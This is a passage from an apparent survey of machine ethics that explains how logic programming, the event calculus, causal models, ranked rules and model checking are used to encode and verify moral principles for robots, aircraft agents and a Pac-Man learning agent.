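| Situation | Cost of moving right | Cost of staying |
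|---|---|---|
| An emergency vehicle and a cyclist | 2 | 1 |
| An emergency vehicle and no cyclist | 0 | 1 |

If the car does not know whether a cyclist is there, it considers the worst case for each option and stays where it is. Staying is the best choice given what the car knows, but the wrong one if the lane is empty. The logic can also express norms that refer to the car's beliefs. "Do not move right if you believe a cyclist is there" permits the car to move when its camera is dirty, while "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist" forbids it.

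Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best choice on the car's information is also the best choice on the actual facts if the car's beliefs are true and settle which norms exist and whether they apply. The problem then reduces to weighted MaxSAT, in which a solver satisfies all the strict constraints and minimizes the total weight of the other constraints it violates. They restate the example to meet these conditions, so that the car has to make way only if it can rule out a cyclist. Staying put then violates no norm, whether judged by the car's information or by the actual facts. But if the lane is in fact empty, the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, although this is no longer a violation under the new norms.

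The logic also limits how designers can state duties. They cannot directly write a duty to tell either the doctor or the nurse, or a duty to know whether a cyclist is there, though they can require the car to check its camera. Asimov's first law would need a separate norm for each combination of robot, person and injury. The logic is not yet ready for use on the road, because Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation to MaxSAT or tested it on large problems.

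The proof about the porridge fails too, because a prohibition on deception no longer implies a prohibition on hiding the tablet. A designer can work around this by adding a constraint that hiding the tablet always involves deceiving the resident, so that the robot counts the deception against hiding it. But if getting him to take the tablet has weight 2 and avoiding deception has weight 1, the robot will still hide the tablet, much as JEREMY would. To prevent this, the designer has to give avoiding deception a higher weight or exclude deception from the robot's options.

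## Exceptions, causes and intentions as logical rules

Singh's prover permitted a lie to the murderer at the door, but most people would reach that verdict more simply, by treating the case as an exception to the rule that lying is wrong. Ordinary logic has trouble with exceptions because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a program contains the rule "if someone asks a question, tell the truth" and the fact that someone has asked. It derives that it should tell the truth. A programmer then adds the rule "if a murderer asks, do not tell the truth" and the fact that the visitor is a murderer. The program now derives both that it should tell the truth and that it should not.

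If the programmer changed the first rule to "if someone asks and is not a murderer, tell the truth", the program would have to prove that the postman is not a murderer before telling him which flat he wants, and the rule would get longer with every further exception.

In a non-monotonic logic, a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. People assume a bird can fly until they learn it is a penguin. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) argue that much moral judgment works the same way. For example, we may judge a theft differently once we know what alternatives the thief had.

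### A default rule in answer set programming

Many researchers in machine ethics write such rules in answer set programming. Here is a program for the question at the door, in which ":-" means "if":

```
asked.
tell_truth :- asked, not exception.
tell_lie   :- asked, exception.
exception  :- murderer.
```

The second line is a default rule. Its "not exception" condition holds whenever the program cannot derive an exception, a principle called negation as failure. A solver then looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that the rules fully support. It tests a candidate set by using it to decide whether each "not" condition holds, then checking that the remaining rules generate exactly that set.

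| Program | Its only answer set |
|---|---|
| As written | asked, tell_truth |
| With the new fact "murderer" | asked, murderer, exception, tell_lie |

With the new fact added, the conclusion that the program should tell the truth no longer follows, and nobody has to edit the rule. A programmer can add one more line to allow for surprise parties as well. Other programs have several answer sets, each describing a possible solution, and some have none.

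Answer set programming also has ordinary negation, written "-murderer", which holds only if the program can derive that the visitor is not a murderer. If the second line contained this instead of "not exception", the program would tell the truth only to visitors it could prove were not murderers. The choice between the two negations therefore determines what a robot does when it has no information about the person asking, so it is partly a moral choice, and a programmer could easily make it without noticing.

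### Aristotle, Kant and Constant on lying

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) uses this technique to compare three positions on lying. In its example, someone in occupied France is hiding a friend, and the people hunting the friend ask where he is.

The program for Aristotle picks the least unjust action, judging each action by its worst consequence. The programmer states that telling the truth leads to a murder, and that lying and murder are both bad. If the programmer does not rank the two, half of the answer sets recommend telling the truth and half recommend lying. Once the programmer adds that lying is better than murder, all of them recommend lying. Ganascia points out that nothing in the system justifies this ranking. The program is also a rather thin version of Aristotle's ethics, since it contains no virtues or practical wisdom.

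The program for Kant does not rank consequences. If "I" adopt lying as my maxim, the program makes everyone else adopt it too. Nobody can trust a person who lies, and a constraint rules out any world in which there is nobody to trust. The only solution is to tell the truth, and the friend's death has no effect on the result. The program can still allow one particular man, Peter, to lie to save lives, since people then stop trusting Peter but can go on trusting others.

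Benjamin Constant, who argued with Kant about this case, thought that general principles give way to more specific ones, such as the principle that we owe the truth only to people who deserve it. In Ganascia's encoding, a listener does not deserve the truth if telling it would have a consequence worse than a lie. Lying is now the recommended action in every answer set. The encoding also specifies a listener for each statement, whereas the Kantian program specifies only the speaker, because Kant treated a statement as a public act.

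Ganascia notes that Constant's program reaches this result without a stated preference for lying over denouncing a friend. Unless the programmer states that murder is better than another act, the code treats murder as worse. It treats lying the same way, so each counts as worse than the other. The Aristotelian program compares them in both directions and ends in a tie. Constant's program reaches the verdict most people want because the programmer wrote its rule to check only whether the murder is worse than the lie.

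### The event calculus and the trolley

Ganascia had to state as a bare fact that telling the truth leads to murder. With the event calculus, which Bob Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, a program can work out such consequences from smaller facts. The calculus describes the world with fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as "the train is on section 2". Events start some fluents and end others. In slightly simplified form, two of the main rules in Berreby and colleagues' version are:

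- *P* holds at time *T* + 1 if an event starts *P* at time *T*.
- *P* holds at time *T* + 1 if it holds at time *T* and no event is known to end it at time *T*.

The second rule is a default, like the one about telling the truth. A living man stays alive unless the program can derive an event that ends his life, so nobody has to list every event that leaves him alive.

Berreby and colleagues applied these rules to the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot formulated in 1967. A train is heading for five workmen. The agent can throw a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push an onlooker off a bridge into the train's path. Most people accept the first action and reject the second, although each kills one person and saves five.

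In the program, the five stand on section 4 of the main track and the person on the side track stands on section 3. Throwing the switch and pushing are actions. Running and crashing are automatic events, which happen by themselves once their conditions hold. The solver produces these two histories:

| Time | After throwing the switch | After pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The train leaves the main track for the side track | The onlooker lands on section 2, and the train runs to section 1 |
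| 1 | It runs to side section 1 | It runs to section 2 |
| 2 | It runs to side section 2 | It hits and kills the onlooker, and stops |
| 3 | It runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | It hits and kills the one person, and stops | |

The printed output for the switch has a small flaw that doesn't affect the verdict. It also moves the train along the main track at time 0, so the train is on both tracks for one step, until the event on the side track takes priority.

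To conclude that an action saved the five, the program must reason about a crash that never happened. It counts one event as preventing a second if the first removes a condition the second needed, every other condition was in place, and the second does not occur. To identify causes, however, the program follows the events that did occur. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own. If a cause must be something without which the result would not have happened, Suzy is not a cause, because the bottle would have broken without her. Berreby and colleagues' program counts her as the cause because the chain of events runs from her throw to the broken glass.

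### Double effect, condition by condition

The doctrine of double effect permits some actions that have both a good and a bad effect. In Berreby and colleagues' version, it has four conditions:

| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | Met | Met |
| The bad effect is not the means to the good one | Met | Not met |
| The agent intends only the good effect | Met | Not met |
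| The good effect is at least as great as the bad one | Met | Met |

Pushing the onlooker meets the condition on the act itself because in this program a push only changes where the onlooker is. The harm comes from the crash, which is bad because it ends a life and the program treats being alive as a right.

The program forbids any action that leads to a bad event which in turn prevents another bad event. This condition on means rules out the push, because the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the five. It doesn't rule out the switch, because the train has already left the main track when it kills the person on the side track, so that death doesn't prevent the others.

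Berreby and colleagues assume that anyone who uses an event as a means also intends it, so their program tests for means and intention with one set of rules. This gives the expected verdicts here, but the program cannot distinguish a person who throws the switch to save five workmen from one who does it because he hates the man on the side track.

Both actions meet the proportionality condition because each trades one life for five. Throwing the switch would fail it if the five were on the side track and the one person on the main track.

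### The same facts under different principles

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divided such a program into four parts. One simulates events and another traces causes, and neither contains any ethics. A third part states what is good, and a fourth states which actions are right. A programmer can replace one part and keep the rest. They demonstrated this with a doctor who has three experimental treatments, each simulated on 100 patients:

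| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Under Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. The next table shows which treatments six of the eight principles permit, first when the good means being helpful and then when it means respecting the right to life.

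| Principle | Good as helpfulness | Good as the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (choose the best total) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
| Do not kill | None | None |
| Kant's rule against using people merely as means | None | None |

Double effect always rules out Gamma because its deaths are a means to its cures. More surprisingly, the utilitarian verdict changes to Alpha, which cures the fewest people, when the rights-based definition of good is used. Under that definition, an event that involves people is good if it does not violate a right, so each patient whose illness stays the same adds one unit of good. Alpha then scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, while Beta scores 50 and Gamma 40. Few utilitarians would see this as a reason to prefer Alpha,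 but because the parts are separate, it is at least easy to trace the result to the definition.

The encoding of Kant is too strict because it forbids any action that has an effect on people other than its aim. It would rule out a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, even though the treatment uses nobody merely as a means. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that these principles could be translated into logic in many other ways, and that they handle intention only implicitly.

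### Beliefs and intentions

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) argues that programs like the one from 2015 lack the logic needed to represent mental states. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary first-order logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, so if we treat knowing as an ordinary relation, it follows that the detective does know that Moe is the killer, which contradicts our starting assumption.

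Their deontic cognitive event calculus avoids this by blocking such replacements inside statements about what someone knows, believes or intends. It combines the event calculus with operators for these states and with a two-place operator for obligation. An action passes their test if:

- nobody can prove that it is forbidden;
- its net value exceeds a set threshold;
- the agent intends at least one good effect, and nobody can prove that it intends a bad one;
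- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

Their trolley threatens two people instead of five. Each death has a value of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. Either action prevents two deaths and causes one, so its net value is 1 if each death is counted once. The programmers also supply an obligation to save the two people. The prover uses this obligation, the agent's belief in it and the agent's knowledge of the situation to derive that the agent intends to save them.

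Their descriptions of the two scenarios contain 39 and 38 formulas, and the longest simulation took 1.116 seconds. Checking the condition on means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. The push fails only that condition, so their system classifies it as wrong without counting the death as intended. Berreby and colleagues' program also classifies the push as wrong, but it always counts a means as intended, so the push fails the condition on intention too.

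To test whether a harm is a means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove everything involved in the harm and check whether the good effect still happens. The two people still survive without the man on the side track, but not without the man on the bridge. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect", and it goes wrong outside these scenarios. For example, if a nurse catches an infection from her patients and then cures them, her infection would count as a means to the cure, because there would be no cure without her. Yet the infection helped nobody.

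An agent passes the test of bad intentions when there is no proof that it intends harm, so an incomplete description makes it look better than it is. Like Olson's test of permissible maxims, the test also relies on showing that no proof exists, which no program can always do. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) only sketches an algorithm for some parts of the problem, though researchers had by then also used the calculus to model weakness of will and virtue ethics.

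Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a good example of why intentions matter. Two self-driving cars have the same utilities and the same options, and each must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine of double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that this difference cannot be inferred from utilities, because an agent can value something highly without intending it, as most people value a million dollars but don't intend to win it.

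They hope to add their test to systems of any design, including neural networks, as long as the system discloses its intentions and prohibitions. They accept that a complete black box would be impossible to verify, because anyone who asked what it intends would have to trust the answer. They also think it important that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they leave this condition out because it requires difficult reasoning about alternatives. The 2017 version cannot handle uncertainty, so *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes an extension that does.

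### HERA and its causal equations

HERA, a software library for ethical robots, describes a situation with equations instead of a sequence of events. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) list the available actions, an equation for each consequence, what the agent intends by each action, and a whole number for how good or bad each action and consequence is. In the trolley switch case, one equation makes the single person die if the agent acts, and another makes the five die if it does not. HERA can then evaluate the same model under utilitarianism, the doctrine of double effect, and a Pareto principle. The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

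Utilitarianism, the Pareto principle and double effect all permit throwing the switch, but they disagree about a care robot that gets Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief has a value of −1, and the health he maintains by exercising has a value of 5. Utilitarianism and the Pareto principle permit the lie. Double effect forbids it because he would not be healthy without the false belief, which makes a bad consequence the means to a good one. If the programmer instead assigns the −1 to the act of lying, double effect still forbids the lie, because it requires that the act itself not be bad. Lindner and colleagues see such disagreements as useful, since a robot could respond by hesitating and asking people what they think.

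Their boat example is more troubling. A boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. HERA permits this under double effect. Lindner and colleagues explain that throwing him out does not count as a cause of his death, because their definition requires that he would otherwise have lived, and he would have drowned anyway. The same problem arose with Suzy's bottle. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) later used separate tests for whether an outcome would still have occurred and whether it was avoidable at all.

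However, a better definition of causation would not change HERA's verdict. In the equations, throwing the man overboard keeps the boat afloat, and his death contributes nothing to that. Even if the throw counted as the cause of his death, the death would be a side effect with a value of −1, outweighed by the value of 3 for the lives saved.

### Causes, intentions and values supplied by hand

These systems derive their verdicts from information that people have to provide:

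| System | Causes | Intentions | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues (2015, 2017) | The conditions and effects of each event | None for double effect, since every means counts as intended | A list of rights or values, with weights or numbers of people |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Rules of motion and facts about the scene | An obligation and beliefs, from which the prover derives an intention | A number for each state, and the threshold |
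| HERA | An equation for each consequence | A list for each action | A number for each action and consequence |

HERA can learn some of its values. In one example, a robot has to learn whether people would prefer it to bake them a cake or kill them. It starts with four equally likely models, in which cakes and deaths are each either good or bad. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its confidence that killing is permissible under the utilitarian principle falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But the designers chose how strongly each observation counts and still wrote the causal equations and intentions.

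An early trolley program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya needed even more help from its programmers. It used abduction, which here means that the program supposes an action, derives what would follow, and rejects the action if the result breaks a constraint. But as Berreby and colleagues point out, the programmers had labelled the killing as intentional in the push case and unintentional in the switch case. They had therefore supplied much of the moral answer along with the facts, and would need to write new labels for every new dilemma. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Pereira and Saptawijaya later used counterfactuals for the condition on means. A program can then check whether the five would have survived if the man had not died, so it doesn't need a label.

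Removing the label does not remove the programmer's influence, as we can see by writing the push in HERA's format. The onlooker dies if the agent pushes him. For the five, a programmer could use either of these equations:

- The five die if the onlooker does not die.
- The five die if the agent does not push.

Both equations predict the same deaths for each action. With the first, the onlooker's death saves the five, so double effect forbids the push. With the second, his death is a side effect, so the push is permissible, like the switch. The second equation is arguably more accurate, because the onlooker's body stops the train whether or not he dies.

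Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program depends on the same choice. It forbids the push because a single event, the crash, both kills the onlooker and stops the train. If a programmer divided the crash into an impact that stops the train and a death that follows from it, the death would no longer prevent anything. The program would then permit the push unless someone had also listed being hit by a train as a violation of a right. Philosophers who defend double effect also have to explain why a person who pushes the onlooker cannot claim to want only the impact. The programs do not explain this, but once programmers have decided how to describe a collision, the same rules can be applied to new arrangements of people and tracks without anyone labelling each death.

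## Agents that rank rules and can be verified

The trolley programs evaluate scenes that a programmer has described in advance, but an aircraft or a care robot has to choose while events unfold, sometimes after its first choice has failed. For such machines, several researchers have put ranked moral rules into a type of control program that engineers already know how to analyse, then tried to prove that the program follows the rules.

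### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention agent stores information about itself and its surroundings as beliefs, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. A programmer also gives it plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In a medication robot, the trigger might be the goal of delivering the two o'clock dose, and the condition might be a belief that the resident is awake. The steps would be to go to his room and offer him the tablet. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, selects a plan whose trigger and condition hold, and carries out the next step.

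These agents usually make only the high-level decisions and leave steering to ordinary control software, so engineers can analyse the decisions without modelling every motor.

An ethical layer can either filter an agent's plans or rank them. Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an early filter, the ethical governor, for autonomous weapons. As Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the governor intercepts any proposed action that involves lethal force, gathers evidence about the situation in logical form, and checks the action against prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes any action that would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position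 that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

Arkin's team assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, and their case studies supplied that information in advance. Shim and Arkin later built a governor for people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers miss their expressions. The governor checks for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with speech or a gesture.

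A veto suits a weapon because not firing is usually an option. An aircraft running out of fuel has to come down somewhere, and if every available landing site is bad, a veto could rule out all of them.

### An aircraft with a ranked list

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) designed an agent that picks the least bad plan for an unmanned aircraft. The same four researchers had already described a prototype called Ethan in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. That paper works through three emergencies they had discussed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

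The designers first rank some general principles. Harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. They then replace these with more specific concerns for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left could hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but may be harmless in the air.

Most of the time the agent does no ethical reasoning. It follows ordinary plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the aviation code that pilots follow, and the designers assume that these plans are acceptable. If it has no suitable plan, or has tried them all without success, it asks a separate planning program for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns it might violate. In one emergency, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. Higher numbers mark worse violations:

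| Plan | Concerns the plan may violate |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule on low flying (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people in it | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

The agent compares the worst violations first, which rules out the field with people. The other two plans tie at rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3, where only the field with power lines has a violation. It therefore lands on the road.

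If the road were blocked, the agent would choose the power lines, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one. A program that added up the ranks would get 10 for the power lines and 7 for the people, so it would land among the people.

The ranking is also crude, because the agent considers only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how severe or likely the violation would be. It therefore treats a field with one walker the same as a field full of schoolchildren, and it ranks a slight risk to the walker as worse than the certain destruction of a power line.

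Charisi and colleagues, who include three of the aircraft's four designers, call its ethical theory a version of W. D. Ross's. Its principles can be overridden, like Ross's prima facie duties, but the agent has a complete ranking of them for every phase of flight. Ross never offered such a ranking.

### Checking every run

In model checking, software explores every state that a model of a program can reach and looks for a breach of a stated specification, whereas a tester tries only some of the things the program might do. Suppose a medication robot may remind a resident up to three times and must notify the nurse if he refuses each time. There are four possible runs, because he may take the tablet after the first, second or third reminder, or not at all. A model checker would go through all four. If the robot failed to notify the nurse after the third refusal, the checker would report that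 run, so the engineer could see where the fault lay.

Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, and for belief-desire-intention agents they add operators such as "the agent believes". Dennis and colleagues used a checker called Agent Java PathFinder. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), an advantage of this tool is that it can check the code the agent will run. It checks the code in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

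For the prototype, Dennis and colleagues checked an emergency in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (2).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) or another aircraft (4).
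- Return to base, which risks hitting another aircraft (4).

The agent turns left first, and if that fails it returns to base. In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so the checker covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved for each of the four concerns that whenever the agent's chosen plan violates it, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates the same concern or one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

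These four statements do not quite prove that the agent always picks the best plan. All four would still be true if it chose the emergency landing over the return to base, because both plans risk a collision of rank 4. The landing is worse because it adds two further violations. Dennis and colleagues note that similar statements can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. In the 2016 article, they state the overall result as a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

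If the planner fails to detect a family in a field and labels the field empty, an agent that lands there still meets the specification. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's plans and labels by hand for each emergency. They also assumed that the aircraft is in only one phase of flight at a time and that its designers know all the phases in advance. If two phases overlapped, the agent might have to compare two concerns that nobody had ranked against each other.

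### When the ranking itself is wrong

The proofs also take the ranking as given. In another of the prototype's emergencies, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards an aircraft with people on board. The text ranks hitting the occupied aircraft as worst, and the agent turns left. The printed program lists the four ranks in reverse order, probably by mistake, so that damaging the unmanned aircraft is worst. An agent that applied the paper's rule to those ranks would carry straight on, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy.

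Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore separate two kinds of specification. The first concerns whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as in the intruder case. For the second, people decide what the right action would be in a particular scenario, and the checker determines whether the agent takes it. Their example is the emergency landing from the 2016 article, with four possible sites, one of them an empty field. The researchers checked the agent with every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

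A check of the second kind can expose a mistake that people missed when they approved the rules. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that runs on Juno, a later version of HERA. If a fire broke out in the dark, the house was supposed to switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave. Its developers assigned −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity, and 10 to people being safe. The total was 9, but the house would not start the evacuation. It applied the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad means to reach a good end. The lights counted as bad because of their negative value, and as a means because people needed them to find their way out. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, switching on the lights also fails the doctrine's condition on intentions, because the house intends the lights to be on and their being on counts as bad.

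The developers could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the evacuation. This seems right for electricity use, but separating effects in the same way would also excuse pushing the onlooker off the bridge.

### Robots that simulate before they act

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two research efforts that had given moral principles to real robots, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. Winfield's work, reported in *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One was the ethical robot, and others stood in for people unknowingly heading for danger.

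The ethical robot's simulator, called a "consequence engine", runs alongside its normal controller and simulates about 30 possible actions every half second, according to Robohub. It also predicts how the people will move. Each action gets a score that combines how close the people and the robot each come to danger with how close the robot gets to its goal. When one person was at risk, the robot could leave its course to block the person's way, even at some risk to itself.

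Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes a robot that sometimes dithered when two people headed for danger at once, and saved neither. New Scientist reported the same year that this happened in 14 of 33 runs. A likely reason is that the robot compared its options afresh every half second, so a small change in position could make the other person the better one to save. A belief-desire-intention agent could avoid this if its programmer made it keep its intention to save one person until doing so became impossible. Winfield thinks even a minimally ethical robot could be useful, though he does not claim that this one is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

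Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to verify this design in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They rewrote the engine in languages suited to model checking and replaced its scores with logical rules about how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. They modelled the robots on a five-by-five grid. The frequencies they calculated for particular outcomes were very different from those in the experiments, so the proofs about the model were doubtful evidence about the robot.

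### A robot with a verified decision module

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that the ethical reasoning has to be separate from the rest of the program. Their robot still simulates its options, but it passes the results to a belief-desire-intention agent that applies Asimov's three laws in order. The agent first compares how close each option lets the person come to danger. If two options are both safe enough for the person, it compares how well each obeys the person's orders, and then how safe each is for the robot. If every option from the normal controller would let the person come too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could move into the person's path. Arkin's governor for weapons, by contrast, could only veto or adjust what another program proposed, so it could not suggest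 a rescue.

The robot also keeps a log of its beliefs, its options and the rule it applied at each step. After an accident, an investigator could use the log to find out whether the robot had misjudged the person's route or applied the laws wrongly.

Bremner and colleagues tested the design with two Nao robots, one of which stood in for the person. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained one dangerous object and one safe one.

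| The "person" | The robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stood still | The dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| Stood still | The dangerous object, on the person's orders | Went to the dangerous object |
| Walked towards danger | The safe object | Blocked the way, then went to the safe object |
| Walked towards danger | The dangerous object, on the person's orders | Blocked the way, then obeyed |
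| Walked towards danger, with an extra rule in force | The safe object | Blocked the way closer to the danger, then went to the safe object |

The extra rule made the robot prefer a meeting point where it would have time to wait, provided the person was still far from danger. Without this rule, the robot misjudged its travel time and approached from the side, but the rule enabled it to reach the person's path in time.

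Bremner and colleagues present one trial, which they call representative, for each set-up and give no success rate. The conditions were also easy. The "person" stopped automatically whenever the robot came within half a metre, and walked at about two centimetres a second, roughly a seventieth of normal walking speed. The robot reconsidered its options about once a second, and in that time a real person could walk more than a metre, which was the distance between safety and danger.

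The model checker examined the decision module with every possible combination of inputs. Bremner and colleagues proved a statement for each law:

- If the robot chose an option that put the person in significant danger, the alternative put them in more.
- If it chose an option further from its ordered goal, the alternative was more dangerous to the person.
- If it chose an option more dangerous to itself, the alternative was worse for the person or for obedience.

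With two options to compare, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. The checker had been checking impossible inputs, including some in which the first option beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. It also rejected the statement that the robot eventually selects an option, because the robot selects nothing when no option is best. The researchers then assumed that all comparisons are consistent, as comparisons of real distances should be. This cut the model to about 1.7 million states, and each proof succeeded after 64 to 76 hours.

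Bremner and colleagues describe the result as the first formal verification of the ethical reasoning in such a robot controller. By contrast, they call the aircraft example entirely hypothetical. The proofs cover only the decision module, which software translated from Python into a form the checker could read. They do not cover the robot's predictions or its walking. Every test and proof involved a single person, so they also leave out the choice between two people, at which the e-puck failed. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that Asimov's laws give no way to make that choice when the robot can save only one.

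### A supervisor for learned behaviour

These robots follow rules that people wrote, but a similar layer can oversee a program that has learned its behaviour from rewards. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special pellet lets the player briefly eat the ghosts for extra points, so a program trained on points learns to eat them. The researchers wanted a "vegan" player that ate no ghosts, without retraining the program.

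Before each move, their supervisor turns the state of the game into facts. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, which combines obligations with rules that allow exceptions, then works out which moves comply with the norms. The program picks the compliant move with the highest learned value. Suppose the learned values are 200 for moving left, because there is a ghost to eat, 40 for moving up and 25 for moving right. If the supervisor rules out left, the program moves up. If no move complies, the supervisor looks for the least bad one, much as the aircraft does.

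The designers can change a norm by editing a rule instead of retraining the program. If they decided that orange ghosts were acceptable food, they could add an exception without changing what the program had learned. The prover's reasoning also shows which norm ruled out a move, even if nobody can explain why the program valued that move at 200.

A supervisor that checks one move at a time can still intervene too late. The program might enter a corridor without breaking any norm and then find edible ghosts at both ends. To avoid this, it would have to look several moves ahead or learn which corridors tend to lead to violations. The supervisor also needs accurate facts, which are easy to get in a video game but much harder from a camera in a care home.

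Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, sketch a general form of this arrangement. Norms define a set of acceptable actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest value. Designers have to decide how to treat actions that no norm mentions. Under a permissive default, any action is acceptable unless a norm forbids it, so a medication robot may hide a tablet in the porridge if nobody thought to forbid that. Under a restrictive default, the robot may do only what a norm explicitly permits or requires, so it might not fetch water for a resident choking on the tablet. If no action is acceptable, Sileno and Zurek treat this as an unresolved conflict between norms. They also point out that hard limits can exclude very valuable actions, so people have to keep reviewing them.

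Other recent work applies verification to learned systems more directly. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a deontic temporal logic by Priya and Rao, who used automated theorem proving to evaluate it on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. *Formal Raising* itself proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, with priorities that designers can adjust and an explanation whenever the system resolves a conflict. The Pac-Man supervisor leaves the learned program unchanged, so the program would eat ghosts again without the supervisor.

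## Utilities, learned principles and language models

The Pac-Man supervisor keeps its norms in logical rules, separate from what the program has learned. Some researchers instead put moral considerations into a formula or a reward, or have a program learn them from people's judgments.

### Adding up pleasure

JEREMY, the utilitarian adviser that Anderson and Anderson date to 2004, applies a single stated principle by arithmetic. Suppose three residents would like music in a shared lounge late in the evening, but a fourth has a migraine. The user rates the music as somewhat pleasurable for each of the three and very displeasurable for the fourth, and rates each of these effects as very likely. Silence makes no difference to anyone.

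- Music: 3 × (1 × 0.8) + (−2 × 0.8) = 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8
- Silence: 0

JEREMY therefore recommends the music. Since −2 is the lowest rating available, JEREMY would recommend it even if the music caused the fourth resident agony. Allowing a rating of −4 would reverse the result, but adding two more listeners would restore the recommendation.

Anderson and colleagues think an ideal version of such a program could follow utilitarianism better than people do, because it would calculate exactly, favour nobody and consider every option. They abandoned the theory because it can permit violations of individual rights, but they kept scoring actions numerically.

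### Four verdicts and a learned principle

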